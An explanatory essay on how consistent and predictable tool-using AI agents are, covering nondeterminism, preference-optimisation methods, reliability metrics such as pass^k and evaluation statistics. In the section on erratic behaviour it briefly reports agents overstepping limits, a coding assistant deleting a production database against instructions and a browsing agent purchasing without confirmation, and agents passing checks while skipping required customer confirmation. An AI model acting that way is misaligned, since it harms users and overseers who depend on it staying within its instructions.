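# Predictability and stability of tool-using AI agents, and whether preference optimisation improves them

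## What is a tool-using agent, and what would make it predictable?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that completes a task by acting through software over several steps. It might look up a record, run code, search the web or change an entry in a database, and the result of each step shapes the next. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, manages the text the model works from (its context) and sets limits such as a maximum number of steps. A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, with all its tool calls and results in order.

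An agent given the same task twice can act differently each time. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes one customer gets a refund and another with the same complaint does not. Developers shape this behaviour in post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned to predict text. One family of post-training methods, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two or more responses. Whether it makes agents steadier depends a good deal on the definition of steadiness.

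### One task, step by step

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and one of them makes a convenient example. A customer wants to change a flight. The ticket is basic economy, and the airline's policy forbids changes to those, so the agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook instead. A good run goes roughly like this:

1. The harness gives the model the airline's policy, a list of tools and the customer's message.
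2. The model writes a line of text that the harness recognises as a tool call: `get_reservation_details`, with the booking number.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the result, including the fare class, to the context.
4. The model generates again from the longer context. This time it writes to the customer, explains the rule and offers to cancel and rebook.
5. The customer agrees. The model calls `cancel_reservation`, then `book_reservation`, and confirms.

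The agent chooses a call, reads the result and chooses again. This tool-using loop continues until the task is finished or the harness hits a limit on turns, time or money. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that the loop is not guaranteed to end if no limit covers it.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one turn of the loop as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

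where $S_r$ is everything the system has to go on at turn $r$ (goal, conversation, memory, tools, state of the outside world), $Y_r$ is the text the model generates, $A_r$ is the action the harness reads out of that text, and $O_r$ is what the tool or the customer sends back. Because $O_r$ goes into the next state, a difference at any point carries forward.

Two runs can match up to step 3 and then diverge. In one, the model writes the offer to cancel and rebook, while in the other it calls `update_reservation_flights` straight away. Yao and colleagues built some of the policy's rules into the tools and left others for the agent to follow, so a forbidden call may go through. A difference of a few words in the generated text can therefore leave different bookings in the database.

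### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most familiar source. A language model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token it knows. A setting called temperature, $T$, governs how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy support agent that can look up the order, escalate, ask a question or deny the request. With their scores and $T = 1$, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so two independent runs would choose differently at this single step 53% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of a lookup rises to 87%, and the chance that the two runs differ falls to about 24%.

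Runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. Scores therefore shift slightly with how busy the server is, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores highest. Coarser number formats make the rounding errors larger, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

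Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and more differences followed. When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

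The fix slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, its own serving software. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so runs are repeatable even above temperature zero. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that test suites and evaluation pipelines take repeatability at temperature zero for granted.

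Even with a perfectly repeatable model, an agent can behave differently from run to run because its tools return different results. For example, a seat may sell between two runs, or a booking system may time out. *τ-bench* removes this variation by giving every run the same database with the same fixed responses, which a real airline cannot do. Setting a random seed does not prevent these differences, or those that arise when the harness retrieves different documents or changes the list of tools, or when the provider updates the model.

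People also word the same request differently. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing to a person, but they give an agent different contexts, so its scores differ from the first token on. Yao and colleagues had a second language model play the customer at temperature 1 and kept the agent at zero, so the agent met the same request in different words each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested wording separately, with five paraphrases of each task.

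### What "erratic" can mean

People call an agent erratic for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The plainest case is unwanted variation between runs, such as when the same complaint leads to a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Other variation is harmless, as when one run of the flight task looks up the customer's profile before the booking and another does so afterwards, but both end with the same offer and the same new ticket. Yao and colleagues designed their scoring to allow any differences in the conversation and the lookups, as long as the final database is right and the customer has the information they asked for. Rabanser and colleagues do measure how similar an agent's paths are from run to run, but they accept that such similarity may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

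Useless repetition is a different problem. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent issues a call it has already made, with the same arguments, and gets the same result. In one example of this failure, a repeated-call loop, an agent had to find unvisited servers on a grid and mark each as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. Checking a flight's status twice and learning the second time that it is late does not count, because the result is new.

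An agent may also fail to recover from an error that it should be able to handle. For example, `cancel_reservation` might succeed and `book_reservation` then time out. A sound agent would try again or hand over to a person, while a brittle one would end the conversation and leave the customer without a flight.

The most alarming erratic behaviour is acting outside the task. Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user.

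None of these is the same as failing often. An agent that wrongly calls `update_reservation_flights` on every basic economy ticket, in all of a hundred runs, fails every time. It would still get a perfect score for outcome consistency, which measures only whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail. Other measures would catch the problem, such as pass^k, the probability that all of *k* runs succeed. A run can also be recorded as a success when the agent broke the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, as the policy requires, and still pass their check because the database ends up as it should.

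So "predictable" has to mean more than "repeatable". A useful standard is whether someone who knows the task could say beforehand the important things about the agent's behaviour: which records it will change, what it will do when a tool fails, and where it will stop. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an agent whose stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.

### How developers train agents

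Developers usually train agents with a mixture of methods, and it helps to know what each one learns from.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to imitate examples. For an agent, an example can be a whole run in which someone, or some other model, handled the task well. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a description of an open training framework, gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

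$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\sum_i \log p_\phi(x_i \mid \text{inst}, x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the example, $x_{<i}$ the tokens before it, $\text{inst}$ the instruction and $\phi$ the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example. SFT uses no explicit bad examples, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

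**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model using people's comparisons of responses. OpenAI set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). After a round of SFT, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, then adjusts the main model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to the SFT model, since a model that strays too far tends to exploit mistakes in the reward model. In this recipe, an episode ends after one response. An agent's run contains many responses, so developers who apply the recipe to agents must decide whether to compare single actions or whole runs.

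**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They started from a mathematical fact about RLHF: for any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right)$$

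where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That last term is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on pairs, which Chen and colleagues write for an agent's actions as

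$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

- $x$ is the context, for an agent the history up to the moment of choice.
- $y^+$ is the better response and $y^-$ the worse one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
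- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference holds the model back.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In step 4 of the flight task, let $y^+$ be the offer to cancel and rebook and $y^-$ the forbidden update. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 (the numbers are invented). When training begins, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the loss at $\beta = 1$ falls to 0.223. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Chen and colleagues chose, it falls only to 0.659. Most of the pressure to change the probabilities therefore remains, so a small $\beta$ lets the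 model move further from the reference model.

**Outcome-based reinforcement learning** uses scored attempts instead of comparisons. The model attempts the task many times, and a check scores each attempt. The check in *τ-bench* could be used for this, since it gives 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the customer received the required information, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the choices in rewarded runs more likely. The reward is easy to obtain where such a check exists, but it gives little information because it arrives only once per episode, however many steps the episode took. Chen and colleagues decided against training on task success partly for this reason.

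People often call all of these methods alignment training, which is reasonable because each fits an already trained text predictor to what somebody wants from it. But outcome-based reinforcement learning is not preference optimisation in the strict sense. It learns from checks of whether a single run succeeded, whereas preference optimisation learns from judgements that one response is better than another, when both may be bad. RLHF uses reinforcement learning but still counts as preference optimisation because its reward comes from comparisons. Some methods are hybrids. One that Chen and colleagues tested ranks runs by task success and then applies DPO to the resulting pairs, which is preference optimisation with a success check in place of the human judge.

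### Stable training and stable behaviour

The word "stability" is ambiguous in this literature. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with better "training stability" than RLHF, which refers to whether the loss and the reward change smoothly during training or diverge. This is not evidence that DPO makes an agent's behaviour steadier.

In one example of instability, Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The software that generated the model's attempts and the software that updated its weights computed slightly different probabilities for the same text, so the model was learning from attempts drawn from a slightly different distribution from its own. Without a correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training, and the loss spiked around step 318. Training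 ran smoothly when the lab either corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree exactly.

Those curves describe the training process, but they don't show whether the finished model would solve the same problem the same way twice. Stable training can produce an agent that rebooks correctly half the time. Training can also collapse and leave a model whose behaviour is almost perfectly repeatable because it gives the same useless reply to everything.

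## How is an agent's reliability measured?

A measure of reliability has to distinguish how consistent an agent is from how often it succeeds, and evaluators have to run the same task repeatedly to measure either. Yao and colleagues established the usual method with *τ-bench*. They give the simulated customer the same instructions in every run of a task, then check the final database to determine whether the run succeeded.

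This check works only if the task has one right outcome. If the instructions don't specify which card the customer wants to use, two sensible runs may charge different cards, and the check will fail one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore repeatedly tested each task and revised its instructions until they found no ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved.

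### At least once, or every time

pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, suits programming, where tests can pick the working attempt out of several. Customer service needs pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed, because each run there serves a different customer and nobody gets to choose the best one. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, Yao and colleagues estimate the two as

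$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. The fraction for pass^k is the share of those picks in which every run succeeded.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Every set of four contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

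A popular shortcut estimates pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives 0.75^4, or 0.32. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an explainer for developers, presents this as the formula for pass^k. The shortcut would be exact if the agent's true success rate were 0.75, but 0.75 is only the rate observed in eight runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that a lucky sample raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For an agent with a true success rate of 75%, pass^4 is 0.32, but the shortcut averages 0.39 over many eight-run samples. The counting estimate averages the true value of 0.32, although a single sample can give a quite different figure, such as 0.21.

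With many runs, the shortcut and the counting estimate give nearly the same result. The explainer's example is a flight-rebooking agent that succeeded in 70 of 100 runs. For *k* = 3, the shortcut gives 0.343 and the counting estimate gives 0.339.

The counting estimate is less useful on hard tasks because it is zero whenever *c* is smaller than *k*. For example, an agent that solved a task four times in twenty and one that never solved it both get zero for pass^5. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, gives both formulas and notes that the estimate does little to separate models when successes are few.

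### Two agents with the same average

A leaderboard that reports average success would give the same score, 75%, to an agent that succeeds three times in four on every task and to one that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Wavering agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass@4 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| pass^4 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

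The all-or-nothing agent is much easier to manage because a developer can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person, whereas the wavering agent may fail on any task. The table also shows why pass^k must be calculated for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 75% to the fourth power gives 0.32 for both agents, but the correct figure for the all-or-nothing agent is 0.75.

The two agents differ in pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds all four times when given the same request four times. Pass^4 is easily misread as the chance that four customers in a row get good service, which is 0.32 with either agent if the customers bring different requests picked at random.

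Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose fixes are checked by automated tests. They combined each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times over the whole set, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Its pass^5 would have been about 0.5% if it had been equally likely to solve every task, and 34.4% if it had either always solved or always failed each one. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably and many more only sometimes.

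Some evaluators divide pass^k by average success to isolate consistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, does this with three runs per task. With *k* = 4, the wavering agent would get 0.42 and the all-or-nothing agent 1. However, the ratio still depends on the success rate. For an agent with the same success rate *p* on every task, the ratio equals $p^{k-1}$, so it rises with *p* even if the agent wavers no less.

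Looking at pass@k and pass^k together avoids some of this. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, reports both from three attempts per task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same score on both measures, so it either passed all three attempts at a task or failed all three. On a different group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, but their behaviour was fairly consistent because the same failures recurred from attempt to attempt.

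### Scoring consistency directly

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, wanted scores for consistency that do not rise simply because an agent succeeds more. Their outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, gives each task *t* the score

$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of the task's runs that succeeded, and then averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. An airline agent that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04. With unlimited runs the all-or-nothing agent would score 1 and the wavering agent 0.25.

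With few runs, the score comes out too high. Consider an agent that succeeds or fails like a coin flip, so that its true consistency is 0. Five flips can come out in 32 equally likely ways:

- In 2 of them all five runs agree, and the task scores 1.
- In 10 the split is four to one, and the task scores 0.36.
- In 20 the split is three to two, and the task scores 0.04.

The average is 0.2. In general, *K* runs add $4p(1-p)/K$ to the true value, so the wavering agent would average 0.40 with five runs instead of 0.25. Two agents with five runs each still come out in the right order on average, but a score from five runs is not comparable with one from twenty. Subtracting the excess is simple: $(K\,C_{\text{out}} - 1)/(K-1)$ has the right average. (Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in this score after an early preprint, so older copies are a poor source for it.)

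Trajectory consistency compares the paths that runs take, through two scores. One looks at the mix of actions and the other at their order:

$$C_{\text{traj}}^{d} = 1 - \frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_t\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}_t^{(i,j)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}^{s} = 1 - \frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_t\sum_{i<j}\hat d_t^{(i,j)}$$

*T* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of runs of each task. Both formulas sum over every pair of runs, *i* and *j*, of the same task. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two distributions. It is 0 when two runs use each type of action in the same proportions. $\hat d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

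Two runs of the flight task might look up the booking and the customer's profile in opposite orders, then cancel and rebook. The mix of actions is identical, so $C_{\text{traj}}^{d}$ is 1. Turning one order into the other takes two substitutions in a sequence of four actions, so $C_{\text{traj}}^{s}$ is 0.5.

Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

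For each resource *r* in the set *R*, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation over runs and $\mu_r$ is the mean. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. Those two runs would give a score of about 0.40. The score compares only successful runs, because a run that stops early uses fewer resources without completing the task.

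The overall consistency score is the plain average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, with the two trajectory scores averaged first.

### Robustness, confidence and harm

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by changing the conditions and dividing the agent's new success rate by its normal one, capping the result at 1. They do this for injected tool failures, format changes such as renamed fields or a different date style, and reworded instructions. Because the ratio uses only average success rates, an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it normally passes and pass ten it normally fails.

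The tool-failure test is also easier than it looks. The software injects a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the real code matches the pseudocode, a fault reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls, which may partly explain why most models scored near the maximum.

Rabanser and colleagues measure what they call predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't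 help users decide which results to check. The Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by using a language model to check each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Severity is the average weight of the worst violation in each task that has one, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of severity and the share of tasks with a violation. The researchers acknowledge that the model's judgements can be unreliable.

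Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint, because rare disasters barely affect an average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.80, including safety would raise its overall reliability to about 0.85. The safety score has a similar weakness on its own, since an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent would therefore want to see the individual violations.

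### Does a capable agent need a reliability score?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring consistency as well as accuracy is redundant only for an agent that always succeeds. They add that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep arriving. Agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways.

I think the objection is stronger than the reply allows, at least for outcome consistency. An agent with average success *a*, where *a* is at least one half, has a true outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. That minimum is 0.25 at 75% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so higher capability limits inconsistency well before success reaches 100%. But agents with 90% success can still differ widely, with pass^8 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90. Accuracy also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Rabanser and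 colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. When they fail, one misnames folders and the other permanently deletes shared documents.

Another objection is that people sometimes want variety. A brainstorming tool that returns the same ideas every time is consistent but useless, and an agent that can take several paths may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and add that training for consistency may hinder the exploration through which a model finds new strategies. They let users reweight the scores or drop those that conflict with their purpose. Overall scores with different weights are not comparable, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

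### Comparing runs with runs

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, offer a more general framework. They choose a function *s* that gives the similarity of two outputs, from 0 to 1, and average it over all pairs of different runs. For *K* runs this is

$$U = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(y_i,y_j)$$

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. If the runs are independent, it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true value, however few runs each sample contains. For example, if *s* is 1 when two runs have the same outcome and 0 otherwise, the coin-flip agent's score averages 0.5 over many samples, whether each sample has two runs or two hundred.

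This also explains the stray 0.2 in the Princeton score. Squaring $2\hat p - 1$ amounts to comparing every run with every run, including itself, and a run always matches itself. With five runs, a fifth of the comparisons are between a run and itself. The shortcut for pass^k has the same flaw, because it can count one lucky run several times.

The similarity function can be strict, requiring identical text, or loose, accepting two answers with the same meaning. Raj and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent, but this seems less useful than estimating its average similarity. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if every pair of answers matches, and a single mismatch shows that the agent is not perfectly consistent.

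Their comparison of whole runs is more helpful, because it separates sensitivity to wording from ordinary run-to-run variation. An evaluator runs the agent several times on the original task and several times on altered versions, then computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[s(\tau,\tau')] + \mathbb{E}[s(\tilde\tau,\tilde\tau')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(\tau,\tilde\tau)]$$

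where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are runs of the original and $\tilde\tau$ and $\tilde\tau'$ runs of the altered task. Suppose that two runs of the same version have an average similarity of 0.7 (these numbers are invented). If an original run and an altered run are also 0.7 similar, the result is 0, and rewording has added nothing to the usual noise. If they are only 0.5 similar, it is 0.4, and the wording is changing what the agent does.

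Raj and colleagues treat the two Princeton trajectory scores as special cases of this. The edit distance does not always meet the mathematical conditions, so they replace it with a smoother measure. They also suggest giving more weight to differences late in a run, because an agent may reasonably explore at the start, but if its final steps still vary, something is probably wrong.

### How many runs does a claim need?

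*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim means little unless it defines failure, states the conditions it covers and is supported by evidence. The number of runs needed depends on the claim.

Showing that an agent is dependable on one particular task takes many runs. An agent with a true success rate of 69% would still succeed in all of eight runs about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate below 99% at the same standard takes about 300 successes in a row. Estimates of pass^k for a single task are even less precise. Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the error in these estimates. For an agent with a true success rate of 75%, eight runs and *k* = 4, the standard error is 0.29, while the true value of pass^k is 0.32. The estimate is therefore nearly worthless for one task, though it becomes usable when averaged over many.

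A claim about tasks *of this kind* needs more tasks as well as more runs. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of the average success rate as

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's true success rate on a task and $\tau^2$ is how much that rate varies between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. With 50 tasks and 8 runs of each, the wavering agent's average has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The all-or-nothing agent's is 6.1, and no number of extra runs will reduce it, because they only repeat what is already known about those 50 tasks.

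A common mistake is to treat repeated runs of the same task as if they were separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Grouping the runs by task gave a standard error of 0.073, while pooling all 400 runs gave 0.025, about 2.9 times too small. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) avoids this mistake when comparing two agents. It randomly draws whole tasks with replacement, including all of both agents' runs on each task, and calculates the difference between the agents. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the error range.

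By this standard, one of the two benchmarks in the Princeton evaluation is small. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26, running each five times. With 26 tasks, an agent that either always passes or always fails a given task, and has a 75% success rate overall, would have a standard error of 8.5 percentage points. The other benchmark, GAIA, tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling and has 165 tasks.

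The most common claim is that one agent beats another on a fixed benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such scores vary by repeating the same evaluation ten times. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for a single pass over all 500 tasks was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model, harness and temperature, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For DeepSWE-preview, it only delayed the point at which two runs first differed, from a median of the 5th token to the 56th. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. One run searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

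If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single pass and $\delta$ the improvement to detect, a standard calculation gives the number of passes that each agent needs as about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With $\sigma$ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent on this benchmark's 500 issues. A 10-point gain can be detected in a single pass. Many published improvements are gains of 2 or 3 points measured in one pass, so some are probably noise. Even 36 passes would only show that an agent is better on those 500 issues.

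Setting the temperature to zero can also lower an agent's performance. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever a model allowed it, and they warn that their scores may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best.

### Differences that more runs do not remove

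Part of the apparent difference between models comes from how evaluators set up the test. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran five small open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, with ten random seeds for each model. Scores barely changed between seeds on single-turn tasks, but varied by up to about 3% on conversations of several turns.

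The format of the conversation mattered more. Some evaluators pass the history to the model as separate messages, the format its developers intended, while others paste it all into one long user message. Models scored 6–8% higher with the intended format. For reasoning models, keeping their earlier reasoning in the context added another 2–5%.

Liu and colleagues then added a few instructions about multi-turn conversations to the standard system prompt. This improved Qwen3-4B at least as much as reinforcement learning typically does. They conclude that rankings are unreliable unless everyone uses the same set-up, since differences of this size can change which model scores higher. Averaging over seeds does not remove these differences, because a better prompt or format raises the score on every run. A researcher who trains an agent and also improves its prompt could easily credit the training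 with the prompt's effect.

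## How consistent are current agents, and are their failures random?

Rabanser and colleagues applied their reliability scores to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model attempted the 26 error-free airline tasks from *τ-bench* and the 165 questions in GAIA. The protocol called for five runs per task at temperature zero. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at default settings.

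The models were not tested on quite equal terms, because the reasoning models ran at a higher temperature, which may by itself make their behaviour vary more. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature zero to rounding and server load. Some of this variation probably came from outside the agent, because agents use the live web in GAIA and a language model plays the customer in *τ-bench*.

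### How often the outcome changes

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is low, meaning that agents often fail tasks they have shown they can solve. Results on the study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, look better. Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 as of mid-June 2026, according to the dashboard's *Benchmark* page. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 on *τ-bench*, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page.

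The protocol called for five runs of each of the 26 *τ-bench* tasks, but the dashboard's results seem to come from three runs of each. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 79.5%, which is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if they all agree and 0.11 if they split two to one, so a score of 0.829 means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results.

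The same arithmetic works for the other agents whose *τ-bench* scores appear on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Agent | Successful runs, of 78 | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0.86 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 0.83 | 5 |
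| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 0.66 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 0.76 | 7 |

Of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.5 must have passed 18 or 19 every time and failed two or three every time, with mixed results on the other five. Its pass^3 is therefore about 0.7, compared with an average success rate of nearly 0.8. Unpredictable outcomes on five of 26 kinds of request would be a lot for an airline.

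Claude 3 Haiku has a similar consistency score for the opposite reason, since it failed 16 to 18 of the tasks in all three runs. On GAIA, the same model, identified from the combined scores, has an outcome consistency of 0.84 with 12.9% accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the same consistency with 79.2% accuracy.

Some strong agents are much less consistent on GAIA. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency falls to 0.60 there, which means that between 42% and 62% of the questions had mixed results, depending on how the runs split. A user who asked it the same question twice would quite often get one right answer and one wrong one. Its accuracy was 62.8%, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

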